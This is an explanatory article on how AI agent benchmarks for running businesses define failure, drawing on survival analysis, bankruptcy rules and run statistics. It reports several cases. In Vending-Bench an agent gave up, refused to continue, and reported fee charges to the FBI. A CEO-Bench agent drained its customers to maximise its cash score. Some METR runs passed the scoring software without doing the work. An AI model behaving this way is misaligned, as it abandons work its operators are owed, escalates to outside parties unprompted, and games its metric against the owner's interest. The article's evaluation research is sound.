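# What counts as failure when an AI agent runs a business or account with no endpoint

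## What does failure mean for a job that has no end?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly reading the current situation, using a tool such as an email client or a payment system, and reading the result. Many of the jobs people give agents have an endpoint. A programming agent changes some code, the tests pass or fail, and the attempt is over. Running a business has no such endpoint. A shop that sold well yesterday has to open again today, and an agent in charge of a shop, a company or a trading account can in principle continue for as long as someone pays for its computing.

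Researchers who study the reliability of these agents often want to know how long they last. Since 2025 they have investigated this mainly in simulated businesses, though a few companies have put agents in charge of real shops. The answer depends on which event a study treats as the end of the agent's working life. This event is called the failure event, or terminal event. It is easy to choose for a light bulb, but an agent that runs a business has several candidates. A run is one continuous period of operation by one agent, from its start until it ends or observation stops. The candidate events can occur far apart in the same run, and some may never occur.

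### One run with several possible endings

An early and much-discussed example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings. It had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and directs a subordinate agent that stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices, as a human worker on site would. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but stops early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

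Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, had the highest average, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one human participant. But in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent never stocked the machine.

The agent's trouble began when it assumed its orders had arrived before they had. It told the subordinate agent to stock the machine and got errors back. Backlund and Petersson point out that it could have fixed this by waiting for the email confirming delivery. The agent also misread the rules, believing that ten days without sales counted as failure, when the real condition concerned unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it wrote to an "executive team" about imminent collapse. At message 245 it sent a formal notice that the business was closing.

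The simulation kept charging $2 a day despite the notice. At message 359 the agent reported these charges to the FBI as an ongoing financial cybercrime. The test software sends a one-line reminder to continue whenever the agent replies without using a tool. At message 391 the agent refused one of these reminders, saying that the business was dead and so there was no mission to continue. Later replies were written as an entry in a crime database (message 411) and a declaration about the laws of physics (message 430), and the last message, number 1,076, is blank.

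The agent still had money. At message 411, it counted $24 lost to fees and $476 left. Backlund and Petersson also give $476 as the lowest final net worth among the model's five runs, so this run very probably ended at about that figure. The $24 doesn't quite match the daily fee of $2, since 18 days of fees would come to $36. At that rate, $476 would cover another 238 days.

It is unclear why the run stopped at message 1,076. It was 924 messages short of the cap, and the agent had $476, enough to pay the $2 fee, so neither stopping rule seems to apply. Backlund and Petersson offer no explanation. When OpenAI's o3-mini stopped making valid tool calls in another run, they let it continue for about 1,300 messages until the simulation terminated, which makes the early end of this run harder to understand.

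Simulated time passes only when the agent uses a tool. If the agent refuses to use tools, no new day begins and no fee falls due, so the bankruptcy rule cannot apply, however many messages follow. Since this was the benchmark's only failure rule, an agent that gave up permanently in this way could never be counted as a failure.

How long this agent lasted depends on what counts as failure. It failed at some point before message 190 if failure means acting on a wrong picture of the stock, at message 245 (23% of the way through the run) if it means announcing closure, and at message 391 (36%) if it means an outright refusal. Under the bankruptcy rule, it had not failed when observation stopped. The answer also depends on how the run's length is measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several measures, including tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that a model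 processes) and elapsed time, and warns that a long run is often a sign of error, because repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. In this run, 685 of the 1,076 messages came after the refusal, and they can have taken up little simulated time, if any.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and its successors keep simulated businesses going far better. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year in a competitive version of the test with an average balance of $11,182. If anything, deciding by inspection which event counts as failure is harder when a model rarely collapses, because unclear cases make up more of the failures.

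### Tasks with and without a final state

The difficulty of defining failure for such a job comes from a known distinction in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto divide its tasks into episodic ones, which have a built-in final state, and continuing ones, which do not. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to tests of AI agents. A game of chess is episodic because it ends in a win, a loss or a draw. So is a request to repair a piece of software, which ends when the repair passes its tests or the agent runs out of attempts. The paper counts trading a live portfolio as a continuing task, along with running a business, where the agent is measured by the balance it accumulates.

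In an episodic task, the total reward is a finite sum, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the final step. A continuing task has no final step, so the sum can grow without limit. An agent that earns one unit per step and an agent that earns two would both have an infinite total. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward that comes k steps after the next one by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and a steady reward of 2 adds up to 200. Discounting makes the scores of endless runs comparable, but it doesn't determine when an agent has failed, because it works by removing the need for a final step.

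Some tasks can be treated as either episodic or continuing. In a textbook exercise, a program has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the designer counts it as a failure when the pole tips past a chosen angle or the cart leaves its track. If the task is episodic, the attempt ends there and its score is the number of steps it lasted. If the task is continuing, the program takes a penalty of −1, someone sets the pole upright, and the work goes on. The designer decides whether the same fall ends the task or is one event within it. An owner who puts fresh money into an insolvent shop faces the same decision.

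In the formal theory, an episode ends when the run enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. A game's end is final by definition, but whether a business has ended for good is a question of fact that researchers can get wrong. In Vending-Bench, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure at message 245, then worked out more than 800 messages later that its products had arrived and went back to selling. If researchers had ended the run at the declaration, they would have wrongly recorded a permanent failure.

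Every study of a continuing task has to stop, and the stopping rules differ. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to the original benchmark. A run there covers a simulated year, and the score is the money balance at the end. Fan and colleagues also use a year, in which the agent runs up to four online stores with a starting stake of ¥100,000, but they cap a run at 4,000 turns and end it early if the model goes three turns without calling a tool. That last rule would very probably have ended the Sonnet run within a few messages of its refusal at message 391, whereas Vending-Bench let the same behaviour continue to message 1,076. Both rules are reasonable, but comparing run lengths across the two benchmarks would be of very little use.

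### The vocabulary of survival

Statisticians have long used survival analysis to measure how long things last. Its methods work for any event, but they don't determine which event to measure. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives three examples: a cancer progressing or the patient dying in a medical trial, a customer leaving a subscription business, and a device first breaking down in the field. In a trial, researchers specify in the protocol and analysis plan which event counts, when timing starts, and how to handle patients who drop out.

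Write T for the time from the start of a run to its failure event. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, or in a sample the share of runs that have not had the event by time t. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given time among runs that have not yet had it. *survivalGPU* (2026) defines it formally as the limit, for a shrinking interval Δt, of

h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt.

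When time is measured in whole days, the hazard rate is the number of runs that fail on a day divided by the number still going that morning. A run is censored if observation ends before it fails, so only its minimum lifetime is known.

Suppose that five agents run identical shops for a study of 100 days, and the failure event is being unable to pay the rent.

| Run | Last day observed | What happened | Runs still under observation that morning | Survival curve afterwards |
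|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Could not pay the rent | 5 | 80% |
| B | 50 | Could not pay the rent | 4 | 60% |
| C | 60 | Computing budget ran out, shop still open | 3 | 60% |
| D | 80 | Could not pay the rent | 2 | 30% |
| E | 100 | Study ended, shop still open | 1 | 30% |

On day 20 one of the five runs fails, so the hazard that day is 1/5 and the survival curve falls to 80%. On day 50 one of the remaining four fails, and the curve falls to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. Run C then leaves the study without having failed. The curve stays at 60%, but only two runs are still at risk, so when D fails on day 80 the curve halves to 30%. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of estimating a survival curve from incomplete data. Cruder methods would put survival at 40% if they counted run C as a survivor, 20% if they counted it as a failure, and 25% if they left it out altogether.

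The same five histories give a different curve if failure means that the agent stops working. Suppose the agent in run E placed its last order on day 10 and paid the rent out of savings from then on, while the other four worked for as long as they were observed. Run E, previously the longest survivor, is now the first to fail. The curve drops to 80% on day 10, 60% on day 20 and 40% on day 50, then reaches zero on day 80, when the only run left at risk fails. Five runs are far too few to estimate anything, but the arithmetic is the same with five hundred.

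The method also assumes that, given a censored run's history, the fact that observation stopped carries no further information about when the run would have failed. A computing budget that runs out on a fixed date doesn't violate this assumption, but the Sonnet run does. If failure is defined as bankruptcy, that run counts as censored at message 1,076, and the method would treat its later prospects as similar to those of agents still buying and selling. But its refusal had stopped the clock, so it could no longer go bankrupt. Statisticians call an ending that prevents another from being observed a competing event, and they treat it separately from ordinary censoring.

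Failure is easy to identify and date when an experiment offers only one way to fail. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes a small reward, which ends the run, or waits for a larger one. Agents took the small reward early in about one in six of the 84,540 runs, which covered eight families of models. Failure is a single recorded action, and agents that waited to the end are censored at step 20, so two people reading the logs could hardly disagree about which runs failed or when. This clarity depends on a task with only two possible moves, and the researchers caution that the task is no proxy for real deployment.

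### Why time-horizon studies do not face the problem

The best-known measurements of how long agents can work come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave agents 170 tasks that take skilled people anything from one second to 30 hours. Software scored every attempt, and the researchers converted each score into success or failure. Where a task had a graded score, they set the pass mark at a human level. For seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each, for instance, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They then fitted a curve for each agent:

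p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

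Toby Ord interpreted these results using survival analysis in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, its success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Under this model, the horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

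He has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding in 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on, but shows that horizon curves alone cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve as a hazard that falls within every task. Zhao also found in four experiments that models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps, so the first hour of a long task may not match a one-hour task. These disagreements are about the shape of the hazard. Neither side needs to argue about what failure is, because each task came with its own test of success.

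That test still needs some checking. METR's reviewers look by hand for runs that satisfied the scoring software without doing the work, and correct the results. But they check whether an agent met a stated criterion, which is a much narrower job than choosing the criterion.

METR also stresses, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and explanations, that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not how long an agent can act alone. It adds that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could take one each. Running a vending machine for a year is neither a set of separate short tasks nor one long task with a finished piece of work to mark at the end. The year could not be split among 365 workers who never spoke, because each day's cash and stock depend on the previous day's orders.

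METR has been moving towards less tidy tasks. Its latest update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. People have to judge whether a design succeeds, but they still have a finished product to assess.

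In the original study, Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. Premature abandonment accounted for 8 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 and 16 of 32 by OpenAI's o1, while repeating actions that had already failed accounted for 12 and 2. These attempts had already been scored as failures, and the behaviours explained why they failed. An agent running a business with no endpoint has no finished product to score, so abandonment and repetition could themselves count as the failure.

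### Six candidate events

Six events could count as failure, drawn from researchers, owners and the rules of existing benchmarks. Most of them would give the Sonnet run a different lifetime.

- Bankruptcy occurs when the agent can no longer pay what the business owes, which never happened to an agent with $476 and a $2 fee.
- Abandonment occurs when the agent stops doing the work although it still could, at message 245 if a closure notice is enough and at message 391 if it takes a refusal.
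- An irrecoverable loop is a stretch of repeated, useless behaviour that the agent never leaves, and here it began somewhere around message 391, though nobody could have known at that point that it would last.
- A false belief is a mismatch between what the agent takes the state of the business to be and what the records show, and the one about the delivery arose before message 190.
- A fall below a performance floor occurs when profit, assets or service drop under a stated minimum, so that a floor of one sale every ten days, the very rule that the agent wrongly thought was in force, would have ended this run on day ten.
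- Removal by a human occurs when an owner or operator takes the business out of the agent's hands, by a rescue, a shutdown or a dismissal, and in this simulation there was no owner to write to.

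## When is a business run by an agent bankrupt?

Most simulations of businesses end a run early if the business goes bankrupt. A ledger records every missed payment, but a business that cannot pay today may be able to pay next week. Some simulations end the run the first time cash drops below zero. Others allow a grace period, which is how long a bad condition must last without a break before it counts as failure.

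### Rules without a grace period

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent writes and runs Python programs to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with corporate clients. The simulator hides what customers want, so the agent has to infer it from sales records and simulated social media. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run is over if cash ever falls below zero. The agent decides once a week, but cash changes daily, so a midweek shortfall can end the company before the agent can react. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and their per-model counts add up to 25 bankruptcies in 48 runs.

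EnterpriseArena, from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), applies the same rule over a longer period. The agent is chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month it can look up a limited amount of information and then take one action: close the books to produce accurate accounts, ask for new capital, or do nothing. A negative cash balance ends the run at once with a score of zero. New capital takes one to six months to arrive, so a company that has secured a loan still fails if its balance goes negative before the money arrives.

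Few agents survive all 11 years. Han and colleagues report that agents survived 16% of runs, although the rates they list for their 11 models average 19%. The difference probably comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its listed rate of 50% cannot come from five runs, the number they report for each model, and the other ten models had 8 survivors in 50 runs, which is 16%. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the same simulator in *Procedural Graphs* and found that unaided agents survived 44% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26% with Grok 4.1 Fast and 6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival rate was therefore 50% in one paper and 6% in the other, which is a good reason not to trust a bankruptcy rate based on a few runs.

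### Rules with a grace period

The ten-day rule in Vending-Bench is a grace period, and Vending-Bench 2 has one of about the same length. E-Commerce Bench also allows ten days. Fan and colleagues based its market of 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent, on data from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. Its payment system is more complicated than in either version of Vending-Bench. The agent pays every cost from its bank account immediately, but when it ships an order, the platform holds the customer's payment in escrow for nine days and then moves it to a wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it to the bank. In one example, the agent pays ¥2,447 for a 40-unit order on the day it places the order and receives the first cash from it on day 16.

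Each morning the simulator charges the day's costs and then checks the bank balance alone. If b_d is the balance on morning d, the running count of overdrawn mornings is

u_d = u_{d−1} + 1 if b_d < 0, and u_d = 0 otherwise.

The run ends when u_d, the number of consecutive mornings with a balance below zero, reaches 10. A single morning at zero or above resets the count. A low-balance reminder includes the ten-day limit, but the agent has no tool for checking the current count.

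The nine days in escrow make this grace period shorter in practice. If an agent ships goods on the first overdrawn day, the payment reaches the wallet on the tenth overdrawn morning, when the run ends. To survive, the agent needs money from earlier sales or must sell off stock for 10% of what it paid.

| Simulation | Starting money | Length | The run ends early when | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
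| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | Cash falls below zero | 25 of 48 (52%) |
| EnterpriseArena | $15 million | 132 months | Cash falls below zero | 81% to 84% |
| Vending-Bench | $500 | 2,000 messages | Fees go unpaid for ten days in a row | No count given |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | 365 days | The bank balance is negative on ten mornings in a row | 10 of 90 (11%) |

The two simulations without a grace period have far more bankruptcies, but they also involve different businesses and models, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

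### How much a grace period changes

The effect of the rule alone is easier to see in a mathematical model. Without a grace period, failure occurs at T₀, the first time the cash balance is below zero, which probability theorists call a first-passage time. With a grace period of g days, failure occurs at T_g, the first time the balance has stayed below zero for g days without a break. Insurance mathematicians call this Parisian ruin, after Parisian options, contracts that take effect only if a price stays beyond a set level for long enough. The balance must become negative before it can stay negative for g days, so T₀ is never later than T_g, and the survival curve with a grace period is never below the curve without one.

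How far apart the curves are depends on how quickly shortfalls reverse. Suppose the balance starts at x, grows by μ a day on average, and fluctuates around that trend as a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) with a daily standard deviation of σ. The chance that it ever falls below zero is

P(T₀ < ∞) = exp(−2μx/σ²).

A grace period multiplies this chance by

ρ = [φ(a) − a·Φ(−a)] / [φ(a) + a·Φ(a)], where a = μ√g/σ.

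Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. A shop with $300 in cash that earns $10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $60, has a chance of exp(−6,000/3,600), or 19%, of ever running short. With a ten-day grace period, a is 0.53 and ρ is 0.26, so the chance of bankruptcy drops to 5%.

The starting cash x does not appear in ρ. It affects whether the balance ever reaches zero, but after that, bankruptcy depends only on whether the balance rises above zero for good before it has spent ten days in a row below zero. A real shop is more complicated, because an agent may react to a shortfall, and an overdrawn shop may be unable to buy the stock it needs to recover.

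Bank regulators have had to make the same choice about borrowers. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, a borrower is in default once a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or sooner if the bank judges that the borrower is unlikely to pay in full. E-Commerce Bench's limit is ten days, which is less than 3% of its simulated year, whereas 90 days would be a quarter of it. The simulations also make no exception for trivial debts and have no way to declare a hopeless business bankrupt early. A shop in E-Commerce Bench fails if it is one yuan short for ten mornings, but a shop with no prospect of selling its stock carries on until its cash is gone.

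### Overdrafts and bankruptcies in E-Commerce Bench

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. In 17 of the 90 runs, the bank balance was negative on at least one morning, and 10 of those runs went bankrupt. Without the grace period, all 17 would have counted as failures, raising the failure rate from 11% to 19%. Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt four times, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt twice each, and the other 14 models never did.

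A business can be in chronic trouble for a long time before it counts as bankrupt under a rule that requires consecutive overdrawn days. The agents spent 177 mornings overdrawn in total, spread very unevenly across runs. One Claude Opus 4.6 run had fifteen scattered overdrafts and survived the year because it never had ten in a row. Fan and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 14.6 overdrawn mornings per run with a standard deviation of 26.8, which implies that one run had about sixty. That run eventually went bankrupt, but it must have gone in and out of overdraft several times first.

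A bankruptcy rule without a grace period can end a healthy business. GPT-5.6 Sol made more money than any other model, finishing with ¥1,431,425 on average, and never went bankrupt. Its overdraft figures imply that its balance was below zero on seven mornings across three of its five runs, all three of which would have ended under a rule without a grace period.

This comparison is limited because the agents knew about the ten days and might have kept more cash under a stricter rule. Larger reserves also seem to reduce earnings. Three models that kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run finished sixth, tenth and eleventh, while the two biggest earners had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

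The bankruptcies look very different. Two GPT-5.5 runs ended on day 17, before any revenue had settled, with deficits of about ¥10,500 each. The model's other three runs did well enough that it still has the third-highest average. Fan and colleagues give a day-by-day account of a slower bankruptcy, by Qwen3.5-Plus. The agent opened four stores on 1 January and spent three fifths of its money on stock, most of which it could not sell. Half of its 24 orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Its bank balance first went negative on 2 May. The agent liquidated three stores one day before the limit, recovered too little, and went bankrupt on 11 May, four months after the purchases that caused the failure.

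### Cash-flow and balance-sheet insolvency

A business is cash-flow insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when they fall due, and balance-sheet insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth. English law, for instance, recognises both tests. A shop with a full warehouse but no cash to pay its bills fails the cash-flow test but may well pass the balance-sheet test.

The simulations all use a cash test, which leaves open what counts as cash. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings in E-Commerce Bench (37%), the agent's wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, and a withdrawal takes ten simulated minutes. It would be odd to call such a shop insolvent when the agent had the money but hadn't moved it. This is still a management failure, perhaps a worse one than a shortage, but of a different kind. Fan and colleagues caution that a withdrawal would not necessarily have saved the business.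 It would certainly not have saved the Qwen3.5-Plus run that collapsed in May, whose wallet never held more than ¥1,598.

There would be fewer failures under a balance-sheet test. The combined balance of the bank account, wallet and escrow fell below zero in 6 of the 90 runs, and including unsold stock could only reduce that number. The same 90 runs contain 17, 10 or 6 failures, depending on whether failure means any overdraft, a ten-day overdraft or a negative combined balance.

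In the original Vending-Bench paper, Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, yet the lowest final net worth they list for any model is $157.25. The distinction helps explain how both could be true. If they mean bankruptcy under their own stopping rule, the bankrupt agents must still have owned unsold goods or left cash in the machine, both of which count toward net worth. They may also be using the word loosely, for any run that went badly.

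### How long an idle agent lasts

Runway is the time a business can go on paying its costs from the money it has, with no new income. It sets how long an agent can do nothing before a bankruptcy rule notices. With a starting balance B, a daily fee f and a grace period of g days, an agent that never buys or sells anything fails on day

B/f + g.

In Vending-Bench, $500 covers 250 days of fees at $2 each. Days 251 to 260 go unpaid, so an idle agent goes bankrupt on day 260. The longest run in the original paper, by o3-mini, lasted 222 days, so no agent in that study could have gone bankrupt through idleness alone. To go bankrupt by day 222, an agent would also have had to lose about $75 on purchases. The rule can therefore bankrupt an agent that tries and buys badly sooner than one that never starts, because an idle agent has no risk of bankruptcy before day 260, however incompetent it is.

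Backlund and Petersson varied the fee and the starting balance with one model, GPT-4o mini, and did five runs per setting. They compared units sold because changing the fee or starting balance itself changes net worth.

| Starting balance | Daily fee | Day on which an idle agent fails | Result for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2 | 260 | Standard setting |
| $100 | $2 | 60 | Significantly fewer units sold |
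| $2,500 | $2 | 1,260 | Slightly more units sold, but with high variance |
| $500 | $5 | 110 | All runs ended before day 100 |
| $500 | $0 | Never | No increase in units sold |

The last row matters most for choosing a failure event. Without a fee, an agent cannot miss a payment, so its bankruptcy rate is always zero. Yet the agent did no better, and Backlund and Petersson report that it seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of working towards a sale. Measuring only bankruptcies would therefore make the agent look perfectly reliable once the fee was removed.

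The $100 setting creates the opposite problem. The smaller balance gives the agent less time to find a supplier and make a first sale, and an idle agent fails 200 days sooner. Any bankruptcy rate would probably rise, even with the same model.

### Capital or competence?

Bankruptcy is still useful as a failure event because the ledger shows whether it happened and on which day. It also costs the owner money, so it is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste than a strange email or a week of low sales.

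Bankruptcy often reflects bad decisions. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a startup for a simulated year with $200,000, and attributes 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to detect adversarial clients. In EnterpriseArena, Lu and colleagues found that agents that asked for capital well before they needed it survived more often. When the researchers gave agents guidance drawn from a graph of recommended steps, such as checking a cash forecast before seeking finance, survival rose from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company and its starting cash were the same with and without the guidance, so better decisions probably explain the gain.

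The date of a bankruptcy is a limited measure of competence. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of its months in EnterpriseArena and lasted 43 months on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked up six times as much information each month and sometimes closed the books or sought capital, but it also lasted 43 months on average. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy worsened. For weak agents, then, survival time largely reflects the company's initial finances and the date of the downturn. Running an idle agent in the same simulation would give a baseline for judging the others.

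An agent can avoid bankruptcy and still lose most of the company's money. Only three of the 16 models in CEO-Bench never went bankrupt, and even in their best runs they turned $1 million into $365,346 (Qwen 3.7 Max), $75,126 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and $43,598 (Kimi K2.6). Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs, on about day 385, but finished its best run with $12.6 million. Counting bankruptcies would rank Kimi K2.6 as a safer manager than Claude Fable 5, although Kimi K2.6 lost at least 95% of the company's money in every run and might not have lasted much longer.

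The strongest models in these studies still go bankrupt, at rates that vary greatly between simulations. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 together went bankrupt in four of nine runs in CEO-Bench and in none of 15 in E-Commerce Bench. The grace period explains only part of this gap. Without it, the three overdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol runs would count as bankruptcies, making the E-Commerce Bench figure three of 15. The rest is probably because CEO-Bench is a harder business to run. Four failures in nine runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. All nine runs also used the same random seed, so they are weak evidence of how these models would do in a different market.

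Some of the survivors had little business left. In its best CEO-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then switched to extracting cash, and had no customers by the middle of the simulation. It finished with $2.4 million. This strategy is sensible when the score is cash on day 500, but it would have left an owner who expected the company to continue with money and no customers.

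## When has an agent stopped doing its job?

An agent can abandon a business long before the money runs out, but a rule that counts only bankruptcy as failure will not detect this until then. The agent may say that it has quit, stop taking actions, or keep acting while the business produces nothing. These can begin months apart in the same run, so each needs its own test.

### Declarations, inaction and unproductive work

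A declaration is a statement in the agent's messages that the business is closed or that the agent will not continue. Such a statement is easy to date, but it is harder to decide which messages qualify. At message 1,729 of a Vending-Bench run, a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and that the business was close to collapse. Backlund and Petersson describe this agent as giving up. But the agent also wrote in that message that it was still tracking its inventory and trying to sell large items, and it had about half of its starting money left. Agents also sometimes keep working after a declaration. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that announced the closure of its business was still sending emails more than a hundred messages later.

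Inaction is easier to detect because software can count the turns in which an agent uses no tool. E-Commerce Bench ends a run after three such turns. The rule never took effect in the study by Fan and colleagues, where all 90 runs either reached the end of the year or went bankrupt.

A count of silent turns doesn't show why an agent went silent. The o3-mini agent that went about 1,300 messages without a valid tool call kept writing that it was advancing to the next day instead of using the tool to do so, which means it had broken down but not quit. Chen and colleagues note on the CEO-Bench project page that one Claude Fable 5 run stopped because of a refusal, which was probably not a decision about the business. Their paper lists one of that model's three runs as a bankruptcy, but it is unclear whether this is the same run.

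An agent can also pass the three-turn test while doing almost nothing. In E-Commerce Bench, skipping to the next morning counts as a tool call, so an agent that only skipped would complete the year. Because it has no costs until it opens a store or buys stock, it would keep its ¥100,000, which is more than three of the 18 models had on average at the end.

Counting skips doesn't show whether an agent has stopped doing its job. Skips made up 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's tool calls and 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but both models skipped about once per simulated day. The percentages differ because Opus 4.7 made about two other calls a day and GPT-5.6 Sol made about nine. The number of other calls is also a poor guide. Kimi K2.6 made slightly more of them than Opus 4.7, yet it lost 30% of its starting money on average, while Opus 4.7 made a profit of ¥159,000. A better test of inaction would count consecutive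 days on which the agent only skipped, and compare them with what the business needed on those days.

A count of actions cannot reveal unproductive work. In the second-shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location, when in fact it had not understood how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors. To detect this kind of work, researchers have to check business records, such as those of sales, shipped orders or paying customers.

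### The day of the last sale

Backlund and Petersson used a measure called "days until sales stop", which is the day of the last sale. They report the average for each model, both in days and as a percentage of the simulated days in the run. Dividing the average number of days by the percentage gives a rough average run length.

| Operator | Days until sales stop | Share of the run | Implied length of run |
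|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 124 days |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 107 days |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 97 days |
| Human | 67 | 100.0% | 67 days |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 129 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% | 90 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 80 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 158 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 35 days |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 62 days |

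The measure detects failures that the bankruptcy rule misses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped after about eight days, but its runs continued for roughly two months.

The human is fourth in the table, below GPT-4o mini, but had reached day 67 after five hours of play and was still selling when the session ended. The human's time is therefore censored at day 67, and ranking the two by days treats the end of observation as a failure. GPT-4o mini's runs continued for about 26 days after the last sale on average.

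The same problem affects any model that was still selling when it reached the limit of 2,000 messages. An agent that uses 20 messages per simulated day can reach only day 100, while one that uses 10 can reach day 200. An agent that checks its business more often therefore has a lower maximum on this measure.

The percentages are also less informative than they look. At least one Sonnet run and one o3-mini run sold nothing. If those runs counted as 0%, neither model's average over five runs could exceed 80%, yet both do. The percentages therefore probably come from dividing one average by the other, as in the last column, which gives long runs more weight. If so, Sonnet's five runs covered about 620 days, and the run with no sales contributed only 18 of them. Leaving it out would raise the figure from 82% to 85%, so a complete failure in one of five runs hardly affects the result.

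### Why the date can change

An unpaid fee is recognisable as a missed payment on the day it happens. The last sale looks like any other sale, and it becomes the last one only because none follows. Probability theorists would say that the first missed payment is a stopping time, meaning that the records up to any given day are enough to decide whether it has happened yet. The last sale is not a stopping time. If observation ends on day τ, the measure is

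L(τ) = the latest day up to τ with at least one sale.

Extending the run can move L(τ) later but never earlier. Suppose a shop sells something every day until day 40, when a delivery is delayed. The goods arrive on day 62, and the shop sells something every day until day 95 and never again after that.

| Observation ends | Last sale | Share of the run | Under a rule of 30 days without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
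| Day 60 | Day 40 | 67% | No failure yet |
| Day 100 | Day 95 | 95% | No failure yet |
| Day 200 | Day 95 | 48% | Failure on day 125 |

A researcher who stopped at day 60 would wrongly record that sales ended on day 40. The percentage is even less stable. It rises and then falls, even though the shop's history up to day 60 is the same in all three studies.

The last column avoids the problem by defining failure as k days in a row without a sale. Failure can then be recognised when it happens, and a longer study cannot change its date. The drawbacks are a delay of k days and some false alarms. If a shop sells something on 30% of days, independently from day to day, the chance that ten empty days follow any given selling day is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. With about 110 selling days a year, a ten-day rule would raise around three false alarms a year. A 30-day rule would raise one in about 400 years, but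 it would detect a real stoppage a month late.

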